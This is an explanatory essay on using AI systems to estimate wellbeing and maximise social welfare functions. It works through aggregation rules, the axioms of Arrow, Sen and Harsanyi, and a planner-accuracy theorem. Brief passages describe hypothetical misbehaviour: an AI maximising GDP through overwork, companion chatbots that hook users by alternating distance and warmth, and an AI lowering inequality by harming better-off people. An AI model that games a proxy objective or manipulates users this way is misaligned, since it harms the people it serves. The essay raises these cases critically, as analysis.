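# Using AI to measure wellbeing and maximise a social welfare function

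## Social welfare functions, wellbeing and objective functions

A social welfare function takes the wellbeing of every person in a society and returns one number, where a higher number means a better state of society. The economist Abram Bergson introduced the term in 1938. *Benefit–Cost Analysis and Distributional Weights*, an overview of the field, traces the idea from Bergson and Paul Samuelson through Amartya Sen to James Mirrlees's theory of optimal taxation. According to the overview, the idea is now used in much of economics but rather less in government.

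Part of the difficulty is surely practical. Applying the function requires a wellbeing figure for each person under each policy being considered, and nobody has those figures. Hendrycks (2024), in *Beneficial AI and Machine Ethics*, a chapter of the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, proposes that AI systems estimate them by predicting from large amounts of data how each person would fare under each option. A further step is to make the social welfare function an AI system's objective function, the quantity that developers train or instruct the system to maximise. Hendrycks assumes a good social welfare function and AI that can estimate welfare accurately, and calls the idea promising in theory but in need of more exploration.

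### Objectives, rewards and predictors

An objective function is a formula that returns a number. Training repeatedly adjusts the system to raise that number, and anything the formula leaves out does not affect the result. In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, the system receives a reward after each action and learns to maximise the sum of these rewards, which is the objective. A city-planning system's reward after each decision could be the change in social welfare.

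Developers can train a predictor on examples with known answers, such as short descriptions of situations that people have rated for pleasantness. The predictor then estimates ratings for new descriptions. Hendrycks describes one that returns −4.6 for pulling a lever so that a train hits one person instead of three, −7.9 for leaving the lever alone, and −6 for touching a coin to the exposed prongs of a plugged-in charger. Amazon's voice assistant Alexa once suggested touching a coin to a charger in this way to a ten-year-old girl who had asked for a challenge. A check against the predictor could have filtered out that suggestion.

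However, these scores are for whole scenes. In the train example, at least four people are in danger, but the model returns a single number. It estimates wellbeing and combines it across people in one step, so nobody can tell from the score how much the one person counted against the three. A social welfare function needs a separate figure for each person (the welfare inputs).

Hendrycks also sketches a weaker use of the same predictor. The system keeps its own goal, and a separate model subtracts a penalty from the value of any action whose predicted wellbeing falls below a threshold. The penalty gives the system no incentive to raise wellbeing further once it is above the threshold. Errors in the predictor matter mostly near the threshold, whereas a system that maximises predicted welfare can be misled wherever the predictor wrongly gives a high score.

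### GDP and cost-benefit totals as stand-ins

Governments already use statistics to guide policy, and an AI system could be given one of these to maximise. The best known is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. Doubts about GDP are as old as the statistic. Simon Kuznets, who prepared the first official US estimates of national income, told Congress in 1934 that one could scarcely infer a nation's welfare from them. The Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP* (2026) observes that governments still watch GDP more closely than any other number.

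Jakobsdóttir and Sturgeon (2026), former leaders of Iceland and Scotland, write in *Countries Need to Look Beyond GDP* that GDP rises when someone fells a forest or cleans up an oil spill, but not when a parent looks after a child. Hendrycks adds that GDP also misses free things like Wikipedia. A free AI tutor that taught millions of people would barely show up in GDP, while an AI that sped up high-frequency trading might add a good deal to it and do little to improve anyone's life.

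GDP is still a reasonable proxy for wellbeing. Countries with higher GDP per person have longer life expectancy, with the steepest gains among poor countries, and average world life expectancy rose from just under 40 years to about 70 over the past century or so as output grew. The link with happiness is less clear. Richer countries are generally happier, but long-run growth does not always bring long-run gains in happiness, which economists call the Easterlin paradox. These correlations may not hold if an AI system maximises GDP, because they come from a world in which nobody was raising it by every available means. In a thought experiment, Hendrycks imagines an AI system that does this by favouring resource-intensive industries or a culture of overwork. GDP counts an hour of paid work but not an hour at home, so every hour moved from home to work raises it, whether or not anyone is better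 off.

Statistical offices have responded with dashboards. The Office for National Statistics' *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026) draws on 59 annual measures and seven quarterly ones. A dashboard helps a minister see what is going wrong, but it cannot serve as an objective function until somebody decides how much of one measure makes up for a loss in another, which is most of the difficulty. The Human Development Index, which the United Nations uses, sets these trade-offs between life expectancy, education and the logarithm of national income per person. The logarithm makes each extra dollar count for less than the one before.

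Cost-benefit analysis comes closer to a welfare function because it does add up effects on people, though it measures them in money. Hendrycks gives the example of a clinic that costs $15 million to build and $7.5 million to run for ten years. The benefits are $10 million in avoided hospital visits, $20 million for an extra year of life for each of 1,000 people, and $10 million in wages, half to five doctors and half to twenty support staff. The net benefit is $17.5 million, so the city builds the clinic. The total doesn't reflect that $5 million shared among twenty modestly paid support staff probably does more good than $5 million shared among five doctors who were already well paid.

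Standard cost-benefit analysis measures a benefit by what the person would pay for it and a harm by what they would accept as compensation, then adds up the amounts. In The Regulatory Review's *Beyond Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2012), the legal scholar Matthew Adler objects that this sum is insensitive to who gains and who loses. It also gives rich people's wishes more weight, since they can pay more. Hendrycks gives an example of the problem involving AI. A shop sells a book for $15 to a customer who would have paid $20, and the shop would have accepted $10, so each side gains $5. If an AI learns exactly what every customer would pay and charges that amount, the price rises to $20, the customer's gain falls to zero and the shop's rises to $10. The total gain is unchanged, so a system that maximises it would rank the two outcomes equally.

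Analysts can adjust the method by multiplying each person's dollars by a weight that is larger for poorer people. Adler (2024), in *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy*, accepts this as an approximation to some welfare functions but warns that it becomes less accurate as policies get larger. He prefers to work with wellbeing directly, which requires defining it.

### What wellbeing is, and how to put a number on it

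Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three families. Hedonists hold that a person's wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists (economists would say preference theorists) hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person, and not only because they are pleasant or wanted.

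Each theory has a standard difficulty. Against hedonism, Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that would give you any experience you liked for the rest of your life without your noticing anything amiss. Many people think plugging in would be a mistake, even considering only their own good. Preference theories avoid that objection, since someone who wants to write a great novel does not want the hallucination of having written one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* recounts that economists adopted preferences because pleasure is hard to measure, while choices can be observed. But people can want odd things. Derek Parfit's example is a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, which a free and unlimited supply satisfies. On a theory that simply counts satisfied desires, the drug improves the addict's life. Objective list theories avoid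 this problem too, but they are accused of élitism because they seem to imply that something can be good for people who neither enjoy nor want it. Some philosophers respond with a hybrid theory, on which the items on the list benefit a person only if the person also enjoys or wants them.

The choice of wellbeing theory changes what an AI system, such as a companion chatbot, would do. On the hedonist view, the chatbot should offer whatever leaves its user happiest over time. On the preference view, developers might treat continued use as a revealed preference (one shown in behaviour) and so train the chatbot for engagement. Hendrycks warns of chatbots that hook people by acting distant and then friendly again. Developers could instead use stated preferences, or idealised preferences (what the user would want if fully informed), though idealised preferences are hard to identify. A chatbot built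 on an objective list would nudge its user to finish projects and learn things.

Applying a theory of wellbeing requires a way to measure it. Psychologists mostly ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, or use phone apps that prompt them at intervals to record how they feel at the time. Health economists use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), in which a year in perfect health counts as 1 and a year with asthma might count as 0.9. The QALY covers only health, so researchers have developed a broader unit, the wellbeing-adjusted life year, in which 1 represents a year of life going as well as possible.

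Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, set out the construction more formally for preference-based accounts of wellbeing. They describe a person by a bundle of attributes *a* (income, health, leisure and so on) and a preference ranking *R* over such bundles, and a wellbeing measure assigns a number *w*(*a*, *R*) to the pair. They require the measure to defer to the person, so it scores bundle *a* at least as high as bundle *b* for someone with ranking *R* if and only if *R* places *a* at least as high as *b*. They argue that a planner who breaks this rule replaces the person's judgement of a good life with the planner's own. They allow the planner to "launder" preferences first by removing those based on misinformation or inconsistency, but how far to go is a moral question. Designers of an AI system that infers preferences from clicks or purchases would face the same question.

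Adler's framework accepts any theory of wellbeing so long as the theory allows comparisons between people, which some economists reject.

### Rules for combining people

Write w₁, w₂, … wₙ for the wellbeing of the n people in a society and W for social welfare. The utilitarian function adds:

W = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

Maximin, the rule associated with the philosopher John Rawls, looks only at the worst-off person:

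W = the smallest of w₁, w₂, … wₙ

Nash welfare multiplies:

W = w₁ × w₂ × … × wₙ

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log w₁ + log w₂ + … + log wₙ, without changing the ranking of societies. Hendrycks gives the example of three people at 2, 4 and 16, whose base-2 logarithms sum to 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. Raising the first person from 2 to 4 brings the total to 8, and so does raising the second from 4 to 8, though the second gain is twice as large. Maximin would not count the second change as an improvement, because the worst-off person stays at 2.

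The logarithm is one case of a prioritarian function, in which a gain counts for more the worse off its recipient is. In general such a function adds up g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ), where g is a curve that always rises but flattens as it goes. The most common choice is the isoelastic function:

W = (w₁^(1−γ) + w₂^(1−γ) + … + wₙ^(1−γ)) / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the inequality aversion, which sets how much extra weight the worse off receive. At γ = 0 the formula is the utilitarian sum. As γ approaches 1 its ranking approaches that of Nash welfare, and as γ grows without limit it approaches maximin. A small gain to someone at level w has weight w^(−γ). The same small gain therefore counts equally for a person at 3 and a person at 10 when γ = 0, but counts 3.3 times as much for the person at 3 when γ = 1 and about 11 times as much when γ = 2.

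Nash welfare needs positive wellbeing figures, because the logarithm is undefined at zero or below and two negative figures multiply to a positive one. If an AI predictor returns −4.6, someone must choose a new zero point before using Nash welfare, and that choice affects how outcomes are ranked.

In Hendrycks's running example, a city committee chooses between three projects for a community of three people, Ana, Ben and Cara. An AI system has estimated how well each person would fare under each project. The table shows these estimates, the result of applying each rule to them, and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality explained below.

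| Project | Ana, Ben, Cara | Sum | Lowest | Product | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health clinic | 6, 8, 4 | 18 | 4 | 192 | 0.15 |
| Education programme | 8, 6, 5 | 19 | 5 | 240 | 0.11 |
| Green park | 3, 7, 10 | 20 | 3 | 210 | 0.23 |

The park wins on the sum. Education wins on both maximin and the product. With the isoelastic function the park stays ahead until γ reaches about 0.57, and education leads for every higher value. So two committees with the same estimates and the same good intentions would build different things, and the whole disagreement sits in one parameter. No value of γ favours the clinic. Line up the figures from lowest to highest and education gives 5, 6, 8 against the clinic's 4, 6, 8, so any rule that treats people alike and rewards gains must put education ahead. (A later passage in the chapter awards the maximin choice to the clinic, but it uses figures that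 do not match the chapter's own table.)

Rules that favour the worst off are most sensitive to errors in estimates of those people's wellbeing. Suppose the predictor estimates Ana's wellbeing with the park at 4 when it is actually 3. The product for the park rises from 210 to 280, so the committee builds it. The same one-point error for Cara, 11 instead of 10, raises the product only to 231 and doesn't change the decision.

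The scores are easier to interpret when converted into the level of wellbeing that, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as the actual unequal distribution. This idea comes from the economist Anthony Atkinson, whose method *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) describes for incomes. With inequality aversion of γ = 1, that level is the geometric mean. For the park it is 5.9, compared with average wellbeing of 6.7; for education it is 6.2, compared with an average of 6.3. Atkinson measured inequality as the proportional gap between the two figures.

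The Gini coefficient is the more familiar measure. Our World in Data's *Measuring inequality* (2023) explains it through two people who meet at random in the street and compare incomes: it is the gap one should expect between them, divided by twice the average income. Damgaard, in *Gini Coefficient*, gives the formula, with xᵢ for the income of person i and μ for the mean:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²μ)

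The double sum runs over every pair of people. G is 0 when everyone has the same amount and highest when one person has everything. That maximum is two thirds for three people and approaches 1 as the population grows. G is more sensitive to changes in the middle of the distribution than at the very top or bottom, so using it also involves a value judgement.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality but not the level of wellbeing, so it is not a welfare function. If all three people had a wellbeing of 1, they would all be miserable, but the Gini would be 0, lower than for any project in the table. An AI system told only to reduce the coefficient could do so by making better-off people worse off. Sen (1973) proposed multiplying average wellbeing by (1 − G), where G is the Gini coefficient, to account for both the total and its distribution. Education also ranks first on this measure, at 5.7.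 The clinic and the park tie at 5.1, though Ana is twice as well off with the clinic and Cara is far better off with the park.

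## What the axioms say about adding up welfare

The committee's choice between the three projects depended on which rule it used. Economists have tried to narrow down the rules by stating conditions (axioms) that an acceptable rule should meet and proving which rules meet them. The results depend heavily on what the welfare scores mean, that is, whether Ana at 6 is as well off as Ben at 6, and whether a one-point rise is the same gain in welfare for Ana as for Ben.

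### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow began with very sparse data, in which each person ranks the options and nobody gives any figures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists the five conditions that he placed on a rule for turning these rankings into a social one:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever rankings people turn out to have.
- Social ordering: the result is a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
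- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, the social ranking agrees.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences always become society's.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the social ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five when there are more than two options.

The three projects illustrate the problem. Ana ranks education first, then the clinic, then the park. Ben's order is clinic, park, education, and Cara's is park, education, clinic. If they vote on the projects in pairs, education beats the clinic, the clinic beats the park, and the park beats education, each by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785. A points system such as the Borda count never produces a cycle, but it breaks the independence condition, because a voter can reverse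 the result between two options by moving a third in their ranking.

The rankings leave out how much people gain. On the original estimates, Cara is five points better off with the park than with education, and Ben is only one point better off. Arrow excluded such information deliberately, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility, "a psychic magnitude in his mind", to another's. The entry shows the cost of this with an example. Peter is rich, Paul is poor, and a policy would move some of Peter's money to Paul. Paul is in favour and Peter is against. Now swap their fortunes, so that the same policy takes from a poor man to enrich a rich one. Paul is still in favour and Peter is still against. A rule that looks only at the pattern of preferences has to judge both transfers alike. (Developers who train language models on which of two answers people prefer also collect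 rankings without strengths.)

### What the figures have to mean

In 1970 Amartya Sen replaced Arrow's rankings with welfare figures and asked which changes to the figures preserve their information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* compares such changes to switching between centimetres and inches when measuring a length. If two sets of figures carry the same information, a social welfare function should rank the options the same way on both. Economists call an assumption about what information the figures carry an informational basis.

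Sen proved that Arrow's conclusion still holds when each person's wellbeing is given as a figure on a private scale, with its own unit and zero. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) gives a short proof. When two options are compared, each person has only two figures, and changing the unit and zero of that person's scale can turn them into any other two figures in the same order. For example, Cara's 5 and 10 could become 5 and 5.1. The rule can therefore use only the order of each person's figures, which brings back Arrow's problem. If the rule must also be continuous (small changes in wellbeing cause no jumps in the ranking) and respect unanimous preferences, it must follow one person's figures and ignore everyone else's.

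Some interpersonal comparison is therefore unavoidable. The table shows which functions each kind of comparison can support, given further axioms.

| What is comparable between people | Changes that leave the information the same | Functions that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Stretching or shifting each person's scale separately | One named person decides |
| Levels ("Ana is better off than Ben") | Any relabelling of the scale that keeps the order and is the same for everyone | Maximin and its relatives |
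| Differences ("Ana gains more than Ben") | Stretching all scales equally, shifting each separately | Utilitarian sum |
| Levels and differences | Stretching and shifting all scales equally | Utilitarian sum, maximin and its relatives |
| Ratios as well ("Ana is twice as well off as Ben") | Stretching all scales equally | All of these, plus sums of powers and Nash welfare |

Blackorby and Bossert show that when only levels are comparable, anonymity (the rule ignores who is who), weak Pareto and continuity leave only rules in which a single position decides. That position could be the worst-off person, the median or the best-off. To get closer to Rawls, one has to drop continuity and add three axioms. Strong Pareto counts a gain to one person as an improvement whenever no one else loses. Separability gives no influence to people whom the choice does not affect. The third axiom rules out an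 extreme taste for inequality. With at least three people, only leximin is then left. Leximin is maximin with a tie-break. If the worst-off are equally well off under two options, it compares the next worst-off, and so on up.

When differences in wellbeing are also comparable between people, the utilitarian sum is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto, continuity and separability. Separability, the axiom people are most likely to overlook, lets a city compare the projects without estimating the wellbeing of people whom none of them affects. Sen's Gini-adjusted average is not separable.

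The product is missing from that result because it needs a true zero, which most survey scales do not define. Adding 10 to everyone's figure, so that the scale runs from 10 to 20 instead of from 0 to 10, shows the problem. The sum still favours the park and maximin still favours education, but the product switches from education to the park, which now scores 4,420 against 4,320 for education.

If the figures have a true zero and are all positive, the remaining functions form one family. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, write it as the power mean:

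W_q = ((w₁^q + w₂^q + … + wₙ^q) / n)^(1/q)

For a fixed population, the power mean ranks options exactly as the isoelastic function does, with q = 1 − γ. It runs from maximin at the lower extreme, through Nash welfare (the limit at q = 0), to the utilitarian ranking at q = 1, and then on to an upper extreme where only the best-off person counts. Someone who can measure wellbeing on a ratio scale can choose any q, while someone who can compare levels and differences but has no zero must choose between q = 1 and the two extremes. This match between the scale and the allowed values of q depends on extra conditions, which Berdoz and Wattenhofer mention only as small technical assumptions. For instance, a rule that follows the median person meets the main conditions they list when only levels are comparable, but it is not a power mean.

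Negative figures cause more problems. Blackorby and Bossert allow them, and with a ratio scale the power must then be above zero, which excludes the product. Figures below zero also get their own multiplier. If the power is ½, the function favours the worse off among people above zero but the better off among people below it. A rise from −1 to 0, for example, counts about twenty times as much as a rise from −100 to −99. Hendrycks's predictor would have this problem, because it gives mostly negative scores for unpleasant scenes. The Kolm-Pollak function is one alternative. It adds up −e^(−κw) for each person, where κ sets the degree of inequality aversion. It needs no zero and favours the worse off everywhere, but it requires a fixed unit, because doubling everyone's figures has the same effect as doubling κ.

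### What happens if Cara uses the scale differently

Suppose Cara's figures are twice as high as they should be, because she uses the scale more generously than Ana and Ben do. Halving them gives 2 for the clinic, 2.5 for education and 5 for the park. The sums become 16, 16.5 and 15, so education now wins. The lowest figures are 2, 2.5 and 3, so the park now wins under maximin. The products all halve, to 96, 120 and 105, so education still wins.

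Suppose instead that Cara's scale is shifted, so all her figures should be three points lower. The table shows the best project in each case.

| Cara's figures (clinic, education, park) | Sum | Maximin | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 10 (as estimated) | Park | Education | Education |
| 2, 2.5, 5 (halved) | Education | Park | Education |
| 1, 2, 7 (lowered by 3) | Park | Park | Park |

Adding a constant to one person's welfare scores doesn't change how outcomes rank by the sum, but multiplying those scores by a positive constant can. The reverse is true when outcomes are ranked by the product. Either change can alter a maximin ranking, but that ranking stays the same if everyone's scores are distorted in the same way, even if the distortion squeezes the top of the scale and spreads out the bottom.

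Halving also reverses the effect of inequality aversion. On the original figures, the park leads at low values of γ and education leads above about 0.57. After halving, education leads at low values and the park leads above about 1.67. A committee that debates γ without asking how Cara uses the scale could therefore choose the wrong project.

The economist Lionel Robbins argued that comparisons between people's satisfactions have no scientific basis. If so, no one can show scientifically which set of figures is right. Sen replied that we can make some comparisons even if we can't make precise ones. For example, we can judge that the burning of Rome was bad overall, however much Nero enjoyed it. Arrow himself later discussed judgements of "extended sympathy", such as whether it is better to be Ana with the park or Cara with the clinic.

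How easily wellbeing can be compared between people also depends on what wellbeing is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that comparisons are hardest to justify on the hedonist view, because only the person concerned can feel the pleasure, and easier if wellbeing consists of resources or other objective goods. On the desire theory, a ready-made method is to score each person's favourite option as 1 and their least favourite as 0. But this treats a modest person on cheap food as no better or worse off than someone who is satisfied only with caviar. The method can also produce strange results. If the original estimates are rescaled so that each person's best project scores 1 and their worst scores 0, the clinic has the highest total, at 1.6 against 1.5 for the park and 1.17 for education, even though no rule that treats people alike and rewards gains could choose the clinic on the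 original scale.

Better prediction does not solve this, because a model that perfectly forecasts everyone's own ratings will also reproduce Cara's generous ones, and its test accuracy will be excellent. Survey research is needed to find out whether people really use rating scales this differently. Without that evidence, an analyst can at least recompute the ranking after stretching and shifting different groups' ratings by plausible amounts, and treat the choice as unsettled if it changes.

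A formula can also introduce an interpersonal comparison unnoticed. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen and Hooker, 2022) describes a bank that uses machine learning to predict the probability that each applicant will repay a mortgage, then chooses the loans that maximise a social welfare function. In the simple version, an applicant's utility is that probability times the size of the loan, so a rich and a poor applicant with the same loan and the same chance of repaying get the same utility. This comparison comes from the formula, since the training data contain only repayments. Chen and Hooker recognise that a loan may do more for someone who is less well off, but the bank would have to decide how much more.

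### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that the utilitarian sum follows from principles about risk. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out his aggregation theorem for a fixed population and a fixed list of possible outcomes. A lottery gives each outcome a probability, such as a 60% chance of education and a 40% chance of the park. The theorem has three premises:

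1. For each person, the ranking of lotteries from better to worse for that person obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk.
2. The ranking of lotteries from better to worse overall obeys the same axioms.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. (This is the ex ante Pareto principle, where "ex ante" means before anyone knows the result.)

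The first premise makes it possible to assign each project a utility for Ana. Her best project, education, has a utility of 1, and her worst, the park, has a utility of 0. If the clinic is exactly as good for her as a 60% chance of education and a 40% chance of the park, its utility is 0.6. Economists call these von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. One lottery is better for Ana than another when its expected utility (the average weighted by probability) is higher. The second premise gives a similar utility for society as a whole.

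By the third premise, social utility can depend only on the utilities of individuals, because two lotteries that are equally good for everyone must be equally good overall. A half-and-half mixture of two lotteries lies exactly midway between them in everyone's expected utility, and in society's too. So social utility must rise in a straight line with each person's utility, and it must be a weighted sum:

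W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

Here uᵢ is the utility of person i and the weights aᵢ are all positive.

An example shows why a curved function, such as the product of utilities, fails. Two people can each have a utility of 4.5 for certain, or they can toss a coin that leaves one of them at 9 and the other at 1. Each person's expected utility from the toss is 5, so the toss is the better prospect for both. But the product is 20.25 for the certain option and 9 whichever way the coin lands. A planner who maximises the expected product would therefore choose the certain option, against both people's interests before the toss.

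Harsanyi had a second argument, in which an impartial observer chooses between societies as if they had an equal chance of being anyone in the society they choose. If the observer maximises expected utility, the result is again a sum. Rawls used a similar thought experiment to reach maximin, but rejected the standard theory of choice under risk for that situation.

Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the premise that expected utility theory applies to society. If two people have an equal claim to something they cannot share, the theory implies that giving it to one of them outright is just as good as tossing a coin, but many people think the coin toss is fairer. Someone who thinks equality matters in itself may reject the Pareto premise, and so may a planner who defers to people's tastes but not to their mistaken beliefs about probabilities.

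### Are Harsanyi's utilities wellbeing?

The best-known objection applies even if all three premises are true. Sen pointed out that the theorem adds up von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, which Harsanyi had not shown to measure wellbeing. Suppose the clinic would put Ana's wellbeing 60% of the way from her worst outcome to her best, but she is cautious and would swap it for a gamble only if the chance of education is at least 75%. If the ranking follows her preferences, the clinic's utility is 0.75, which reflects both how good the clinic is for her and how much she dislikes risk. If everyone's utility is a curved function of wellbeing, the sum of utilities is also a curved function of wellbeing and may well be prioritarian, so the theorem would not support the utilitarian sum.

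*A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (Weymark 2012, first published in 1991) formalised the objection and made it widely known. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) suspect that some of the objection's success had little to do with its merits. In their account, economists who already disliked utilitarianism tended to accept Sen's criticism without examining it much, while those who used utilitarian models made little effort to answer it.

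Harsanyi answered that if a planner should maximise a weighted sum of these utilities, refusing to call them welfare merely hides the fact that the planner is a utilitarian. The philosophers John Broome and Mathias Risse used the formal theory of measurement to try to justify treating these utilities as welfare. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that they found a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had missed, but rejects their proposal on normative grounds.

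Greaves defends Harsanyi differently, arguing that "wellbeing" probably had no precise scale before he gave it one. The objection assumes that it did, and that Harsanyi's utilities might fail to match it. But the way Bentham and Mill wrote about happiness did not settle whether one improvement was exactly twice as large as another. Greaves concludes that Harsanyi was entitled to use choices under risk to fix the scale and then ask whether utilitarianism was true on it, which makes the dispute mostly about words.

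This seems a good defence of Harsanyi, but it does not help someone who wants to add up survey scores. A life-satisfaction rating is not a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, since nobody derived it from comparisons between lotteries. So even if Harsanyi was right, his theorem gives no reason to add up ratings rather than, say, their logarithms.

Greaves accepts a separate objection, that the theorem does not fix the weights. Each person's utility scale has an arbitrary unit, so one can double Ana's utilities and halve her weight without changing the weighted sum. Halving Cara's figures in a plain sum has the same effect as halving her weight. To treat people equally, a planner needs a way to compare their units, which the theorem does not provide.

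### The case for giving priority to the worse off

Prioritarians usually start from the Pigou-Dalton principle. Under this principle, moving some wellbeing from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement, provided that the total stays the same, nobody else is affected and the gap between the two does not grow. In the park project, moving one point from Cara to Ana changes the scores from 3, 7, 10 to 4, 7, 9. The sum stays at 20, so a utilitarian is indifferent, but the product rises from 210 to 252. Under maximin, this transfer is also an improvement, but giving the point to Ben instead would be neither better nor worse than leaving it with Cara.

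A power mean satisfies the principle only if q is below 1. With q = 2, the function depends on the sum of squares, which falls from 158 to 146 after the transfer from Cara to Ana, so a planner using it would count the transfer as a loss. Arrow's conditions and anonymity do not exclude such a function.

The argument for prioritarianism starts with anonymity, strong Pareto, continuity and separability. For three or more people, these axioms together imply that the function adds up g(w) for each person, where g is the same rising curve for everyone. Pigou-Dalton makes the curve flatten as wellbeing rises. If the ranking must also stay the same when all wellbeing figures are positive and are multiplied by the same positive number, the curve has to be isoelastic, and only γ remains to be chosen. Each step is plausible on its own, and strong Pareto ensures that making someone worse off merely to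 reduce inequality never counts as an improvement.

The coin toss is the main difficulty, because a prioritarian who chooses the certain 4.5 for each person gives both of them a worse prospect. The prioritarian can reply that the planner knows somebody will end up at 1, and that the coin toss looks good to both people only because neither knows who it will be. This reply is reasonable, but it means giving up Harsanyi's third premise. Prioritarians can instead apply their function to each person's expected wellbeing. They then keep the third premise in this case but give up the second, because they no longer rank lotteries by expected social value.

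Greaves's argument also applies here, because "one point from Cara to Ana" has a definite meaning only if there is already a fact about how large a point is for each of them. If the scale is partly a convention, so is the distinction between a utilitarian who uses one scale and a prioritarian who uses another. A planner therefore has to fix the scale first and then choose γ for that scale, and should not apply a γ taken from a study of income to life-satisfaction ratings.

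### When the number of people changes

The theorems so far assume a fixed population, as do Berdoz and Wattenhofer. Total and average wellbeing then rank the options identically, because every option's total is divided by the same n. Programmers often use a mean for convenience, and the power mean already includes the division by n. But policies on housing, health or childcare can affect how many people are born, and when population size varies, total and average wellbeing can rank the options differently.

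Suppose adding childcare to the education programme leads a couple to have a child, Dan, whose wellbeing will be 4, and changes nothing for anyone else. The total rises from 19 to 23, but the average falls from 6.3 to 5.75. A planner that maximises the average would therefore reject the childcare, even though nobody is worse off and Dan's life may be well worth living. More generally, the average is higher if people who would have below-average wellbeing are never born.

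The total has the opposite problem. Twenty people at a wellbeing of 1 have a total of 20, which is more than the 19 that Ana, Ben and Cara have under education. With enough people, a population whose lives are barely worth living can outrank any population of people with excellent lives. Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

Using the total also requires more information than before. If the scale is relabelled to run from −5 to 5, the education figures become 3, 1 and 0, which total 4. Dan's figure becomes −1, which brings the total down to 3. Childcare now has the lower total, though nobody's life has changed. The average ranks the two options the same way on either scale, but a planner that maximises the total needs to know which score corresponds to a life that is neither good nor bad to add. Blackorby, Bossert and the economist David Donaldson made this choice explicit in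 a version of the total that subtracts a "critical level" from each person's wellbeing before adding. Moving the scale down by five points has the same effect as setting the critical level at 5.

Extinction is the extreme case. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, study how much risk of human extinction a benevolent planner should accept in return for faster growth from AI. Their planner maximises

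W = ∫ e^(−ρt) u(C(t)) M(t) dt

Here C(t) is human consumption at time t, u is the utility from it, M(t) is the probability that humanity still exists, and ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future. The formula adds nothing after extinction, so extinction counts as zero. If u is positive, survival adds to welfare, but setting the zero of u above the utility of ordinary life would make extinction score higher than survival. Average wellbeing is undefined after extinction because an empty population has no average. Growiec and Prettner find that the planner would give up a great deal to reduce the risk and might prefer not to develop the technology. The exception is when utility can grow without limit, because the possible gains from abundance can then outweigh the loss of everyone.

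## Theory of maximising a welfare function, including a wrong one

The axioms rank states of society that have already been described, but a planner has to choose actions over many years without knowing exactly where they will lead. Berdoz and Wattenhofer model such a planner and work out how good its information must be to come close to the best achievable result.

### Turning a welfare function into a reward

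They start from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model behind reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probability of moving to each possible next state. In their social version, a state describes everyone in the society and their surroundings. The actions are the decisions that people have delegated to the AI system, such as setting a tax rate. The reward for taking action a in state s is the expected welfare of the state that comes next:

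r(s, a) = E[W_q(u(s′))]

Here s′ is the next state, u(s′) lists everyone's utility in it, and W_q is the power mean. The planner's objective adds up welfare over all future periods, with a discount factor β between 0 and 1 that makes later periods count for less:

E[W_q(u(s₁)) + β W_q(u(s₂)) + β² W_q(u(s₃)) + …]

With β = 0.9, welfare ten periods later counts about a third as much. Berdoz and Wattenhofer call an AI system aligned if and only if it always takes actions that maximise this quantity.

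A real planner doesn't know the true probabilities or everyone's utilities, so it needs a world model, which gives approximate probabilities, and a random sample of people to act as assessors. For each action, the planner draws K possible next states from the world model and asks the assessors how well off they would be in each one. It then does the same for the states that could follow, up to some horizon, and takes the action with the highest estimated total.

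The main theorem is about how accurate the world model has to be. For any tolerance ε, there is a planner whose expected discounted welfare is within ε of the best possible, provided that

D < ε²(1 − β)⁴ / (8R²)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and the predicted probabilities, which measures how far apart the two distributions are and equals 0 when they match. The theorem uses its value for the worst-predicted state and action. R is the range of discounted welfare, which is the range of utilities divided by 1 − β.

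Suppose utilities span 1 and β = 0.9, so R is 10, and the tolerance is a tenth of that range, so ε is 1. The permitted divergence is then about 1.25 in ten million. If an event has a true probability of 50%, the model's estimate must be within about 0.025 percentage points of it. No forecast of a tax reform's effects is close to that accurate. The condition is stricter for a more patient planner, and at β = 0.99 the permitted divergence is ten thousand times smaller. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a planner with a rougher model might still do well, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

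The computation is also infeasible. With the same figures, a perfect world model and only two actions, the formulas require looking at least 64 periods ahead and sampling more than 700 million possible next states (K) for each action, with the sampling branching again at every step. The utilitarian function never needs more than 2K assessors, however large the population, but here 2K exceeds the population of almost any country. Maximin is harder to estimate from a sample because it depends only on the worst-off person. A random sample of 1,000 from a million people has a 99.9% chance of missing that person.

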